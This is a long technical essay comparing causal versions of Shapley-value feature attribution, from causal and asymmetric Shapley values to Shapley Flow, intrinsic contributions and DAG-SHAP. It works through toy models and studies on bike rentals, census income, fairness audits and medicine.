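Few analysts could draw a complete causal graph of their features, and even a complete graph doesn't make every v(S) identifiable if there are hidden common causes. Heskes and colleagues therefore ask the analyst only to sort the features into groups, put the groups in causal order, and label each group that has more than one feature. Earlier groups may affect later ones, but not the reverse. The label is "confounded" if the features in the group are correlated because of a hidden common cause and don't affect each other, and "not confounded" if they influence each other. The result is a chain graph, which has arrows between groups and undirected links within them.

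The simplest case has one feature in each group and no hidden common causes. As before, let R be the set of all features outside S. Then

P(X_R | do(X_S = x_S)) = Π over j in R of P(X_j | parents of j).

We draw the missing features in causal order, each from its distribution given its direct causes. Causes in S have the values we set, and the others have the values we have already drawn. We never draw the features in S, so their causes don't affect their values.

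The theorem extends this to groups. Let pa(g) be the features in the groups that have arrows into group g. Then P(X_R | do(X_S = x_S)) is the product, over all groups g, of

P(X_{g∩R} | X_{pa(g)}) if g is confounded, and

P(X_{g∩R} | X_{pa(g)}, x_{g∩S}) if g is not confounded.

The two cases differ only in whether we use x_{g∩S}, the known values in the same group. We use them when the features influence each other and ignore them when the features share only a hidden cause. Every factor is an ordinary conditional distribution, so we can estimate it from observational data.

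The proof uses the three rules of the do-calculus. Setting a feature has no effect on earlier groups, so we can ignore it there. Setting it affects later groups in the same way as observing it. Within the feature's own group, the label determines whether we ignore the setting or treat it as an observation.

Suppose the bank puts education first and then income and debts together, and that S contains only income. We first draw education from its distribution among all applicants, because income comes later and can't affect it. If income and debts are confounded, we then draw debts from applicants with that education, whatever their income. If income and debts influence each other, we draw debts from applicants with both that education and the known income.

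Marginal and conditional values are also special cases of causal Shapley values. If we put all features into one confounded group, causal Shapley values become marginal ones. If we put them all into one group that isn't confounded, they become conditional ones. Anyone who reads marginal or conditional values causally is therefore making the corresponding assumption, perhaps without knowing it. Conditioning does treat a correlation as causation in both directions, as Rozenfeld said, but this is correct if causation really does run both ways.

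Because each group has only one label, an analyst can't say that obesity and sleep apnoea influence each other and also share a genetic cause. A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes no hidden causes link different groups. If parents' wealth increases both a person's education and their income, the formula treats the whole correlation between the two as an effect of education. The method can compute every v(S) partly because it rules out, by assumption, the cases in which v(S) isn't identifiable.

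The pseudocode in the paper's supplement draws the missing features of a confounded group independently of each other, but the theorem requires drawing them jointly because their common cause still correlates them. Independent draws would change the total to be divided in Model B with a hidden common cause, but they make no difference for models that are linear in the features.

### The bike-rental study

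The main demonstration uses daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. Heskes and colleagues gave the model seven features:

- the number of days since January 2011 (trend)
- two cyclical variables for the time of year (cosyear, which is −1 on 1 January and +1 on 1 July, and sinyear)
- temperature, "feels-like" temperature, wind speed and humidity.

They trained an XGBoost model, which adds up many small decision trees, for 100 rounds on 80% of the days and explained its predictions for the remaining days. Their causal order put trend first, then the two seasonal variables, then the four weather variables. They labelled the seasonal pair confounded and the weather group not confounded, explaining that they had "no clue" how to represent the relations among the weather variables. To estimate the conditional distributions, they assumed the seven features were jointly normal.

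Across the test days, marginal values attributed the predictions mainly to temperature. Causal values attributed much more of the high summer rentals and low winter rentals to the season.

Two days in 2012 show the difference most clearly. One was in October, at 13 °C, with a prediction of 6117 rentals. The other was 3 December, at 13.27 °C, with a prediction of 6241. (The October date is the 10th in the paper but the 9th in a figure by Bucur in *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*.) Thirteen degrees is cool for October and warm for December. Marginal values gave nearly the same explanation for both days, with most of the weight on temperature and almost none on the season. A variant that always adds causes before their effects put most of the weight on cosyear. Causal Shapley values gave substantial weight to both cosyear and temperature, and they differed between the two days.

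Model A reproduces the pattern if we read x1 as the season and x2 as the temperature. If x2 stays at 3 and x1 changes from 1 to −1, the marginal values stay at (0, 6), but the causal values change from (0.5, 5.5) to (−0.5, 6.5), because a temperature that high is more surprising in the colder season. This matches how people talk about the weather, and it is an advantage over marginal values.

However, the conditional values for Model A would change in exactly the same way. To see what the causal graph adds, we would have to compare causal and conditional values, both averaged over all orders, but the paper doesn't show those conditional values for the bike data. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis in *shapr* with the same causal order. They plotted conditional and marginal values averaged over all orders, along with two versions restricted to causal orders, but not the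 causal values averaged over all orders. Their results fit the original account of the other methods, but don't show how much the causal values for season and temperature depend on using do() instead of conditioning.

I also doubt that the numbers for season would stay the same if the distributions were estimated better. Trend, the day count, determines the time of year exactly, so once it is set, cosyear and sinyear add no information. With exact distributions, much of their credit would go to trend. This doesn't happen in the study because a joint normal distribution captures only linear relations, and over two full years the day count has almost no linear relation with cosyear. The confounded label also allows impossible combinations. When cosyear is set to its value for 1 January, sinyear can still have its value for early April, and no date has both.

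In a second application, described in the supplement, Heskes and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell people with mild cognitive impairment or early Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. The causal order began with gender, age, education and the number of APOE4 alleles (a genetic risk factor), followed by the protein amyloid beta and then two other biological markers. Causal and marginal values were quite similar because the features depended only weakly on each other. Using a causal graph makes little difference when little of a feature's effect passes through other features. Bucur lists later medical studies that used the method, on the spread of COVID-19, where three plausible partial graphs were considered, and on deaths among dialysis patients.

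### Do people explain things this way?

Heskes and colleagues defend their method partly by appealing to human intuition, using the norm theory that psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller set out in 1986. It holds that people explain an event by contrasting it with a more normal alternative, and that what counts as normal depends on the context. A Shapley value involves a similar contrast, in which the distribution of the absent features represents what is normal. Marginal averaging compares 13 °C in December with the temperature on an average day of the year, but most people would compare it with an average day in December.

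This is a good argument for letting the reference distribution depend on the season, but it gives much less guidance on how to share the season's indirect effect. In Model A, causal Shapley values give x1 half of that effect, a share that norm theory doesn't predict. According to some theories the paper cites, people judge causes by sampling different possible scenarios, which fits averaging over all orders. According to others, people mostly credit the root cause when events follow one another in time, which fits adding causes before their effects. The authors conclude that the better choice may depend on the context.

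They ran no user study and left the question to later work. Six years later, there still seems to be no published study of whether causal Shapley values make sense to people or help them. The available evidence is about related questions.

In an early test of the equal split, *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 people a small decision tree that predicted disease risk from fever and cough. They asked how much credit each symptom deserved when a patient had both. The most common answer was an equal split, as in the Shapley value. But neither symptom caused the other in this example, so the result doesn't show how people credit a cause that works through another feature.

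In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, Cheung, Qiao and colleagues (2026) asked 90 people about a causal chain in which a man instructs another to attack a victim, who then dies. After rescaling to a total of 100, participants gave the attacker an average causal rating of 58.4 and the instigator 41.6. Three further studies also found higher ratings for the attacker, which counts against a general tendency to credit the root cause. When asked, participants thought the harm more likely to happen without the attacker than without the instigator, yet they rated the attacker as more of a cause. This is also awkward for the idea that people assign credit by imagining how things would have gone otherwise.

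I would be cautious about applying this to season and temperature, because intentions had a large effect on the ratings and seasons don't have intentions. Still, it suggests that people's intuitions about causal chains vary too much to single out one formula.

*Outcome-Explorer* (2021) compared SHAP with an interactive causal graph in a study of non-expert users, but the graph replaced the Shapley values, so the study didn't test causal Shapley values. In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (2024), Wan, Belo and colleagues report a field experiment at a public employment service. Counsellors used a model that predicted a jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment, and some also saw SHAP explanations. These counsellors made worse decisions when the explanation displayed a feature that conflicted with their prior beliefs. Wan and colleagues attribute this to "causal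 overattribution", in which people focus on the conflicting feature and neglect other relevant ones. If people already read ordinary SHAP values as causal claims, that is some reason to make the values causally accurate. But explanations can also make decisions worse, as they did in this experiment, and a correct causal graph wouldn't necessarily prevent that.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of Shapley variants, omitted causal ones because the generative models or assumptions they need are often impractical in fast production systems. Its 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews with explanations from eight variants or with none. They found the explanations clearest when the method drew each absent feature separately, which ignores every correlation and is about as far from a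 causal account as a method can get. Conditional values raised their confidence the most, but no variant reliably improved the accuracy of their decisions. A study of causal Shapley values would therefore need to measure the decisions people make, since explanations can seem clear or inspire confidence without improving those decisions.

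## Should causes be credited before their effects?

Causal Shapley values average over every order of adding the features, so in Model A (f = 2·x2, with x1 = 1 and x2 = 3), x1 gets only half of its indirect effect. If X1 causes X2, counting the orders in which x2 comes first may seem odd. Frye, Rowat and Feige had already proposed leaving those orders out, in *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019).

Their method gives each order π a weight w(π). The weights are zero or positive and add up to 1, and the asymmetric Shapley value of feature i is

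φᵢ = Σ over all orders π of w(π) · [ v(P(π) ∪ {i}) − v(P(π)) ],

where P(π) again stands for the features that come before i. Equal weights of 1/n! give the ordinary Shapley value. Other weights generally give up only symmetry, as a single fixed order does. Game theorists had studied such rules long before, under the names "random-order values" and "quasivalues".

Frye and colleagues write that their values "uniquely satisfy" the other three axioms, but this describes a whole family of rules, one for each choice of weights. Even the family needs a further condition, that a player who never lowers the value can't get a negative share. Without it, weights of 2 and −1 would also satisfy all three axioms in a two-player game.

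The case against symmetry rests on redundant features. Suppose X1 causes X2, and we can work out either one exactly from the other. Knowing one is then as good as knowing the other, so symmetry gives them equal credit. But one might want to give X1 all the credit because it is the cause. Whether one should depends on the question the attribution is meant to answer.

### Root causes and immediate causes

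Root-cause weighting, which the paper calls "distal", allows only orders in which known causes come before their effects, and weights those orders equally. Immediate-cause weighting, or "proximate", allows only orders in which effects come before their causes. If we know nothing about the causal structure, both reduce to the ordinary Shapley value. If we know only that one feature causes some others, we can place it before them and leave the rest of the order unrestricted.

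For Model A with the graph X1 → X2, root-cause weighting adds x1 first and attributes 1 to X1 and 5 to X2. Immediate-cause weighting adds x2 first and attributes 0 to X1 and 6 to X2.

If x1 is the season and x2 the temperature, root-cause weighting measures how much the season alone changes the expected number of bike rentals, and how much today's temperature then adds. Immediate-cause weighting shows whether the season still matters once we know the temperature, and in Model A it doesn't.

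The order matters here only because conditional expectations reflect the link between the features. Under marginal averaging, Model A would give (0, 6) in either order. Frye and colleagues therefore use conditional expectations throughout their asymmetric calculations.

### Income, admissions and brain recordings

Their first experiment used census records and a neural network that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, race and native country before the other eight features, which include education and marital status, and allowed any order within each group. Only one in 495 of the possible orders of the twelve features meets this condition. They then averaged, over the data, each feature's contribution to the predicted probability of the correct answer. These averages add up to the accuracy the model gains from its features.

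Sex had a relatively small symmetric value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3% of the accuracy. That is a lot here, because the model is right about 85% of the time but 76% of people fall into the same income class, which leaves little accuracy to divide. Sex gains because the asymmetric value credits it for helping to predict marital status, household relationship, occupation and weekly hours. However, the calculation conditions on sex instead of setting it, so any association with these later features counts, including one created by how the sample was drawn.

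The second experiment tested for discrimination in two synthetic college admissions datasets, which include each applicant's gender, test score and department. In the "fair" data, the college admits 62% of men and 38% of women, but only because women mostly apply to the more competitive department. In the "unfair" data, the rates are 64% and 36%, and men also benefit from referrals by other men, which the dataset doesn't include.

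The two cases are hard to tell apart by their admission rates or by symmetric Shapley values, which generally give gender some credit in both. Frye and colleagues used a form of immediate-cause weighting that always adds department before gender, so gender gets credit only for what it adds once the department is known. Gender's value vanished for the fair data but not for the unfair data.

This test is useful, but it depends on the causal graph. Suppose an unrecorded trait, such as previous experience, affects both the choice of department and the chance of admission. Department is then a collider, and men and women within the same department could have different admission rates even without discrimination.

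The third experiment used a recurrent neural network that detected seizures with 98.3% accuracy from one-second brain recordings of 178 time steps each. Time puts the steps in a complete order, so the asymmetric values give all the weight to that order. They fell about 100-fold after the first 25 steps, while the symmetric values varied by less than a factor of ten over the whole recording. To check what the asymmetric values mean, the researchers trained a separate network on the first t steps for each t. The networks' accuracy closely followed the running total of the asymmetric values.

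So the first 25 steps contain nearly all the information the network needs, but this doesn't mean they matter more to a seizure. Most seizures last 30 to 120 seconds, and each recording is an arbitrary one-second sample, so adding the steps in reverse would presumably concentrate the credit in the last 25. The comparison with the symmetric values also doesn't isolate the effect of order, because those values used a different value function, based on marginal averaging.

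### Two separate choices

Heskes and colleagues point out that the choice of orders is independent of the choice between conditioning on features and setting them, which gives four combinations. The *shapr* software described by Jullum and colleagues has separate settings for the two choices. The table shows all four combinations for Model A, using root-cause weighting for the asymmetric versions.

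| Causal structure | Symmetric conditional | Asymmetric conditional | Symmetric causal | Asymmetric causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 → X2 | (0.5, 5.5) | (1, 5) | (0.5, 5.5) | (1, 5) |
| X2 → X1 | (0.5, 5.5) | (0, 6) | (0, 6) | (0, 6) |
| X1 ← Z → X2 | (0.5, 5.5) | (0.5, 5.5) | (0, 6) | (0, 6) |
| X1 ⇄ X2 | (0.5, 5.5) | (0.5, 5.5) | (0.5, 5.5) | (0.5, 5.5) |

Changing the order can't correct for a hidden common cause. In the third row, neither feature causes the other, so root-cause weighting doesn't favor either order. Asymmetric conditional values still give x1 a share of 0.5, although setting X1 would not change X2. Only the causal value function removes this share.

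In the first two rows, by contrast, the two asymmetric versions agree. If causes always come first, we already know an effect's causes whenever we know the effect, and setting the known features has the same consequences for the others as observing them. Heskes and colleagues prove this for any causal order of groups, provided features within a group are correlated because they influence each other and not because they share a hidden cause. Their bike study assumed a hidden cause for one group, and the two versions were still almost indistinguishable.

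The two value functions no longer agree if effects are credited before their causes. For Model B (f = x1·x2) with X1 → X2, root-cause weighting gives (0, 2.5) with either value function. Immediate-cause weighting gives (−1.5, 4) under conditioning and (3, −0.5) under the causal value function. Both signs change because observing a high x2 raises the expected value of X1, whereas setting x2 doesn't. Anyone who uses immediate-cause weighting therefore needs to say which value function they used.

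Restricting the orders also saves computation. In the bike study, the causal order allows only 20 of the 128 coalitions. *Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) proves that computing exact asymmetric values is tractable in some settings where computing ordinary Shapley values is not.

### An arrow of zero strength

Asymmetric values can change abruptly when the causal graph barely changes. Heskes and colleagues demonstrate this with XOR, a function of two binary features that is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. The features interact non-additively in the model f itself. Suppose they are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Knowing only one of them doesn't help predict the output, so v(∅) = v(1) = v(2) = 1/2. If the output is 1, then v(12) = 1. Each feature adds nothing if it comes first and 1/2 if it comes second, so the symmetric values are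 (1/4, 1/4).

Adding an arrow X1 → X2 with zero strength changes neither the data nor the model. But root-cause weighting then allows only the order with x1 first, so its values change to (0, 1/2). The symmetric values stay at (1/4, 1/4), whether they are marginal, conditional or causal.

Leaving arrows of zero strength out of the graph doesn't avoid the problem, because a very weak arrow has almost the same effect. Suppose X1 influences X2 slightly, so that the two are equal with probability (1 + ε)/2. When x1 = x2 = 0, the output is 0 and the values are as follows.

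| Version | No arrow (ε = 0) | X1 → X2 with strength ε |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric causal | (−1/4, −1/4) | (−1/4, −1/4 + ε/2) |
| Asymmetric | (−1/4, −1/4) | (0, −1/2 + ε/2) |

As ε shrinks towards zero, the symmetric causal values return smoothly to their values without the arrow, but the asymmetric ones don't. With ε = 0.02, the features are equal in 51% of cases. This would be hard to distinguish from independence in a small dataset, yet under the asymmetric values, the decision to draw the arrow determines whether x1 gets half of the credit or none.

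XOR is also a counterexample to Frye and colleagues' statement about their census results that the features placed first get at least as much credit as before. Placing x1 first reduces its share from 1/4 to zero.

### Causes that work together with their effects

Root-cause weighting can give a root cause very little credit. In Model B, x1 gets none, because knowing that x1 = 1 leaves the expected output at its average of 0.5. When two features produce an effect only together, a fixed order credits all of it to the feature that comes last.

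Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, make this their main objection. They measure how much of an outcome's variance each feature explains. In one of their examples, X1 and Y are independent standard normal variables, X2 = X1 + 2Y, and the outcome is

T = (X1 + X2)² = 4·X1² + 4·Y² + 8·X1·Y.

The two squared terms have a variance of 32 each, and the product term has a variance of 64. If x1 comes first, it gets 32. Then x2, which brings in Y, gets the other 96, including all 64 from the product. This split would point an engineer looking for the root cause of a fault towards the effect, x2.

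The same pattern appears in data on violent crime in US communities. The percentage of residents aged 12 to 29 explains 7.6% of the variance in crime rates on its own, and the percentage of men who have never married explains 9.2%. Together they explain 22.7%, more than the sum of 16.8%, although one would expect less than the sum because the two features are strongly correlated. If age comes first, the marriage feature gets 15.1%, well above what it explains alone.

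Kelen and colleagues recommend generalised additive models, which sum a separate function of each feature and so can't contain such interactions. With the same two features, an additive model explains only 10.8% of the variance, and the second feature is credited with less than it explains alone, as intended. But this removes the joint effect from the model without determining how to divide the credit for it, and the loss of accuracy can be large. For air pollution in five Chinese cities, the unexplained share of the variance rose from 63% to 83%.

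Additive models don't remove the problem entirely, because features can interact in the value function even if they don't in f. Let A and B be independent standard normal variables, X1 = 0.1·A + B and X2 = 0.1·A − B. The linear model 5·X1 + 5·X2 predicts A perfectly, but either feature alone explains only about 1% of A's variance. Whichever feature is added second gets credit for the other 99%. Kelen and colleagues looked for cases like this in their real datasets and found none.

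### When is a fixed order justified?

A fixed order is easiest to justify when the features become known at different times. The order then doesn't depend on how strongly X1 affects X2, or whether it does at all, so a weak arrow can't cause a jump in the attributions. Each feature's credit also has a clear meaning, which is how much the prediction changed when that feature became known. In the XOR example, the feature that became known first should therefore get zero credit. Heskes and colleagues accept that asymmetric causal values may be preferable when the temporal order is clear, although they consider symmetric ones much less sensitive to mistakes in the causal model.

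A similar argument applies in medicine, where genes can affect a tumour's stage but the stage doesn't change the genes a patient was born with. To explain predictions of relapse in colorectal cancer, van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, placed a group of genetic features, including gene activity in the tumour, before tumour stage in the causal order. They measured performance by the C-index, which is roughly the proportion of pairs of patients that a model ranks correctly, with 0.5 for guessing. Leaving out the genetic features lowered the C-index only from 0.754 to 0.731, which makes them look unimportant, but their symmetric Shapley value was 0.130. Using the causal order raised that value to 0.173 and lowered the value for tumour stage from 0.091 to 0.062.

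Van de Wiel and colleagues used asymmetric conditional values rather than causal ones. They didn't know why the genetic features were correlated with age, sex and tumour site, so they couldn't choose the label that causal values require. They warn against interpreting the asymmetric values causally without further assumptions.

Requiring the genetic features (G) to come before the stage (D) also put them before age (C) more often, although nobody assumed that genes affect age. If G must come before D, the permitted orders are GDC, GCD and CGD, so G comes before C in two-thirds of the orders instead of half. This may help to explain why the value for age fell from 0.021 to 0.010.

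A causal order can also prevent a misleading explanation. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise blood glucose. Given a high glucose reading, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely, so symmetric conditional values make carbohydrates look protective. If carbohydrates are credited before glucose, they correctly get zero.

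However, the same rule treats two equally informative features differently depending on where the outcome lies in the graph. If X affects the outcome through M, X comes first and gets credit. If the outcome affects M and M affects X, M comes first and X gets nothing, because X adds no information once we know M. Martin and Haufe regard this as inconsistent. Their criticism is fair if asymmetric values are meant to measure how informative a feature is, but less so if the aim is to trace a prediction back to its causes.

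Fairness auditing is the other main use. With symmetric conditional values, an exact copy of a sensitive feature receives part of that feature's credit. Kumar and colleagues observe that if B is known to cause its copy C, root-cause weighting gives C zero and leaves the values of B and any third feature A as they were without the copy. C does get zero, but the values of A and B can change if the permitted orders are weighted equally. Those orders are ABC, BAC and BCA, so A comes before B in only a third of them, compared with half before C was added. A's share therefore changes exactly as it did in the symmetric case. To avoid this, an auditor has to deliberately choose unequal weights, such as 1/2 for ABC and 1/4 for each of the other two orders.

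The results depend on how much causal knowledge the analyst supplies. Kumar and colleagues also see this as a significant limitation, whereas Frye and colleagues consider it an advantage that the method works with any amount. The dependence is a problem for an audit, since two auditors could reach different figures for the same model because one had drawn more arrows in the causal graph. It is less serious in a test like the one for college admissions, where the order follows from a judgement that applicants' choice of department is a legitimate reason for different admission rates. Auditors can state that judgement in advance, and others can dispute it.

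## Can credit go to arrows, or to a feature's own variation?

Every version so far gives each feature a single number. In Model A (f = 2·x2, with x1 = 1 and x2 = 3), 0.5 of x2's value comes from x1 and the other 2.5 from the noise U, so one number for x2 has to combine the two or leave one out. Several researchers have therefore proposed crediting something smaller than a whole feature, either an arrow in the causal graph or the part of a feature that its causes don't determine.

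### Credit for arrows

*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) adapts an example from Pearl. The season affects rain and sprinkler use, and either can wet the pavement. A model uses the sprinkler and the wetness to predict whether the pavement is slippery. Marginal values give the season no credit, because the model doesn't use it. If the season determines everything else, root-cause weighting gives it all the credit. Causal Shapley values share the credit between the season and its effects, so a feature can lose credit just because someone added its effects to the graph.

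Shapley Flow credits the arrows instead. Each arrow carries the latest value of a cause to its effect. Every variable starts with its value from a background case, such as another person in the data. The method then sends the values of the case being explained through one arrow at a time and records how the output changes. The change depends on which values have already arrived, so the method averages over orders. Suppose the output is 1 if either of two inputs is 1, and both inputs change from 0 to 1. Cutting either arrow alone leaves the output at 1, so measuring credit that way, without averaging over orders, would give both arrows zero.

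The method considers only the orders in which a depth-first search could follow the arrows. It starts at a variable without causes, picks one of its arrows, updates the variable at the other end, and continues from there in the same way until it reaches the output. It credits the change in the output to every arrow on the path, then backs up to the last variable that still has an unused arrow. The final credits are averages over all the ways of ordering the arrows at each variable.

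Without this restriction on orders, an arrow's credit could depend on where the graph is cut. A cut divides the graph into an upstream part, which contains the variables without causes, and a downstream part, which contains the output. The downstream part can be treated as the model, and the arrows that cross the cut as its inputs. Wang and colleagues require the credits on every cut to add up to the change in the output, and an arrow that crosses two cuts to get the same credit in both. Shapley Flow is the only method that meets these requirements along with linearity and a rule that an arrow with no effect gets zero credit. The requirements also imply that the credit entering a variable equals the credit leaving it.

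To apply this to Model A, we give U its own node, with an arrow to X2. Averaged over background cases, X1 → X2 carries 1, U → X2 carries 5, X2 → output carries 6, and the arrow from X1 straight to the output carries 0. Each cut adds up to 6, as 1 + 5 or 0 + 6. The features' scores add up to 7 instead, because Wang and colleagues define a feature's score as the sum over its outgoing arrows, which gives 1 for x1 and 6 for x2. This is harmless as long as nobody adds up numbers from different cuts.

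In Model B (f = x1·x2), the arrows X1 → output, U → X2 and X2 → output each carry 1.25 of credit, and X1 → X2 carries 0. The zero is the average of 0.5 and −0.5, the indirect effects that the two rival conventions gave earlier.

Wang and colleagues point out that each variable without causes gets credit equal to its asymmetric Shapley value, but this is true only if U is also a player. X1 and U have no causal order, so they share the 2.5 in Model B equally, whereas root-cause weighting with only x1 and x2 as players gave 0 to x1 and 2.5 to x2.

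Shapley Flow requires a complete causal graph and an equation for each variable. The researchers fitted these equations with XGBoost and treated the noise in a continuous feature as the difference between its predicted and actual values. For a categorical feature, the noise has to be sampled. Suppose the equation gives a feature a 30% chance of being 0 and a 70% chance of being 1. The noise is a random number between 0 and 1, and the feature is 0 if that number is below 0.3. For someone whose value is 0, the method repeatedly draws the noise from between 0 and 0.3 and averages the results.

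In tests on linear models, only Shapley Flow recovered both the direct and the total effect of every feature without error. Marginal values got the direct effects exactly right but missed the effects that pass through other features. This is expected, because the other methods give one number per feature and the test measures two effects.

The application to real data is more informative. The model predicted survival from 18 demographic and laboratory measurements of 9,932 people in a US nutrition survey. Wang and colleagues explained its prediction for one 40-year-old against a 35-year-old background case. Age raised the predicted risk by 0.10 under marginal values and 0.16 under asymmetric ones, but conditional values gave it −0.26, as if being older were protective. This person's magnesium level was typical of someone older than 40, so learning the true age lowered the expected age and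 the risk with it. Conditioning gave x1 a negative share of Model B for the same reason. Shapley Flow split the effect of age into a part that went directly to the prediction and a part that went through blood pressure.

In a second dataset, about income, the direct and indirect effects of age had opposite signs when averaged over 1,000 people, as did those of sex. Combining them into a single number per feature would have partly cancelled them out. The researchers describe their causal graphs as oversimplified, so the figures illustrate the method and are not findings about health or income.

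### Dividing the credit at each variable

Singal, Michailidis and Ng (2021), in *Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models*, also credit arrows, but they use a separate Shapley calculation at each variable. Their method had no noise terms until Singal and Michailidis (2024) added them in *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models*.

The recursive method, as they call it, first divides the change in the output among the variables without causes. It then moves down the graph. At each variable, the players are the outgoing arrows, and the value of a set of arrows is the credit the variable would have received if only those arrows had passed on its change. Arrows outside the set keep sending the background value. Every order of the arrows leaving one variable counts equally, and there is no order between arrows that leave different variables. The resulting credits are the only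 ones that satisfy four axioms:

- the credit entering a variable equals the credit leaving it, and the total equals the change in the output
- interchangeable arrows from the same variable get equal credit
- an arrow that makes no difference gets zero
- credits are linear.

The method came from a problem in mediation analysis, the study of how much of an effect passes through intermediate variables. Suppose X2 = X1 and Y = X1·X2. When X1 changes from 0 to 1, so does Y. Pearl's natural direct effect lets the change pass only through the arrow X1 → Y, so Y stays at 1 × 0 = 0. The natural indirect effect lets the change pass only through X2, so Y stays at 0 × 1 = 0. Both effects are zero although Y rose by 1. The recursive method averages over both orders of the two arrows. The second arrow always adds 1, so each arrow gets a half. For linear equations, the method gives the same answer as the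 path coefficients introduced by the geneticist Sewall Wright in 1918, which multiply the coefficients along each path.

Credits also depend on the background case, as Singal and Michailidis show with an election in which two of three voters choose candidate 1, who wins. If all three voters were undecided in the background case, the two supporters get 2/3 each and the third voter gets −1/3. If the third voter already opposed candidate 1 there, the supporters get 1/2 each and the third voter gets zero.

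The recursive method needs a complete and known structural causal model, and it averages over the noise, which can leave much of a single prediction unexplained. In Model A, changing x1 from 0 to 1 raises the expected output by 1, and the method divides only this 1. It leaves out the other 5, which come from the unusually high U. Entering U as an ordinary variable without causes avoids this problem, and the arrows in both small models then get the same credits as under Shapley Flow.

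The time needed to compute the credits exactly can grow exponentially with the number of arrows, so Singal and Michailidis estimate them by sampling. With 900 samples, estimating one arrow's credit took about 90 seconds in a graph with three layers of seven variables, but about seven hours with five layers.

### What a feature adds of its own

In *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021) credit each feature's own noise instead. In their example, a delay to train A delays train B, which in turn delays train C. B's intrinsic causal contribution to C's delay counts only the delay that B adds to whatever it inherited. Comparing what happened with a world in which B arrives on time would credit B even if B was late only because it waited for A.

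Their other example is a document that three authors write in turn. The last author receives the whole text and could have changed any of it, so an intervention on the final document affects all three sections. In the intrinsic sense, each author contributed one section. Janzing and colleagues consider both notions valid but think the intrinsic one is often closer to what people want to know. For example, the driver of a bank's money van could steal the money, but someone studying the bank's revenue wouldn't list the driver as a major influence unless thefts happened fairly often.

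To calculate the contributions, we substitute the equations into one another until the output Y depends only on the noise terms N₁, …, Nₙ. A variable without causes is its own noise term. The players are the noise terms, and the value of a coalition S is the uncertainty about Y that remains once we know the noise terms in S, with a minus sign:

v(S) = −Var(Y | N_S).

Here Var(Y | N_S) is the average variance left in Y once the noise terms in S are known. One can use entropy instead of variance. The noise terms are independent, so none has to come before another, and the ordinary Shapley formula averages over all orders. The contributions add up to the total variance of Y.

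In Model A, the output is 2·X2 = X1 + 2·U. Its variance is 1 + 4 × 0.75 = 4. Knowing X1 reduces the variance by 1 and knowing U reduces it by 3, in either order, so X1 contributes 1 and X2, through its own variation U, contributes 3.

In Model B, the output is 0.5·X1² + X1·U, which has a variance of 1.25. Knowing X1 alone reduces the variance by 0.5, knowing U alone doesn't reduce it, and knowing both reduces it to zero. The other 0.75 comes from the product X1·U. The formula splits it equally, so X1 contributes 0.875 and X2 contributes 0.375.

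These figures describe the spread of outputs over all cases, so they don't explain why one prediction is high. In Model A, U accounts for 3/4 of the variance, but for 5/6 of the prediction's difference from the average in the case with x1 = 1 and x2 = 3.

Nobody can set a noise term directly, so it is unclear whether such a contribution is causal. Janzing and colleagues respond with what they call a structure-preserving intervention. An experimenter observes the causes of X2, draws a new noise value from the usual distribution, and sets X2 to the value the equation gives. The joint distribution of all the variables stays the same, but the experimenter now knows the noise value, and any association between that value and the output must be an effect of X2.

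The contributions also depend on how far back the graph goes. If we leave X1 out of Model A, X2 has no causes in the graph and contributes all 4. The paper accepts this as part of the meaning of "intrinsic". Similarly, if two authors each write a section of a document, a reader who has never heard of the first author will credit the second with both sections.

A more serious difficulty, which Janzing and colleagues note, is that different equations can fit the same graph and the same joint distribution but lead to different contributions. Suppose that in Model A, X2 is instead 0.5·X1 + U when X1 is positive and 0.5·X1 − U when X1 is negative. U is symmetric around zero, so the joint distribution of X1 and X2 doesn't change, and we couldn't tell which equation is right even from perfect observational data. But knowing U alone no longer reduces the variance of the output, because we don't know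 whether to add or subtract it. The contribution of X1 rises to ½·1 + ½·4 = 2.5 and that of X2 falls to 1.5. The Shapley Flow credits also change. For the case with x1 = 1 and x2 = 3, those of X1 and U go from (1, 5) to (3.5, 2.5).

### Setting one arrow at a time

DAG-SHAP is meant to keep the detail of arrows while still giving each feature a share of one total. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, treat the arrows as the players, including those from the features to the output. For a set S of arrows,

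v(S) = E[f(X) | do(the arrows in S carry the values of the case)].

In the bank's model, setting the arrow from education to income makes incomes respond to a doctorate, while the education value the model receives still varies as usual. Setting the arrow from education to the output gives the model a doctorate as input, while incomes still respond to education as it usually varies.

DAG-SHAP averages each arrow's contribution over all orders in which the arrows entering a variable come before those leaving it, with equal weights. Each feature's score is the sum over its outgoing arrows, and the scores add up to f(x) − E[f(X)]. In Shapley Flow, the features' scores can add up to more than this total because the credit for X2 → output includes credit that X2 received from X1. DAG-SHAP gives X2 → output only the credit left after X1 → X2 has had its effect.

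The method requires the distribution of each feature given its direct causes and a complete graph without hidden common causes. It doesn't need the noise terms, so both equations for X2 in the example above lead to the same DAG-SHAP values. This is an advantage over the intrinsic contributions and Shapley Flow.

The table compares the results for the two small models. For Shapley Flow, it shows the credits on two different cuts.

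| Method | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric causal | (0.5, 5.5) | (1.5, 1) |
| Root-cause weighting | (1, 5) | (0, 2.5) |
| Shapley Flow, arrows leaving X1 and U | (1, 5) | (1.25, 1.25) |
| Shapley Flow, arrows entering the model | (0, 6) | (1.25, 1.25) |
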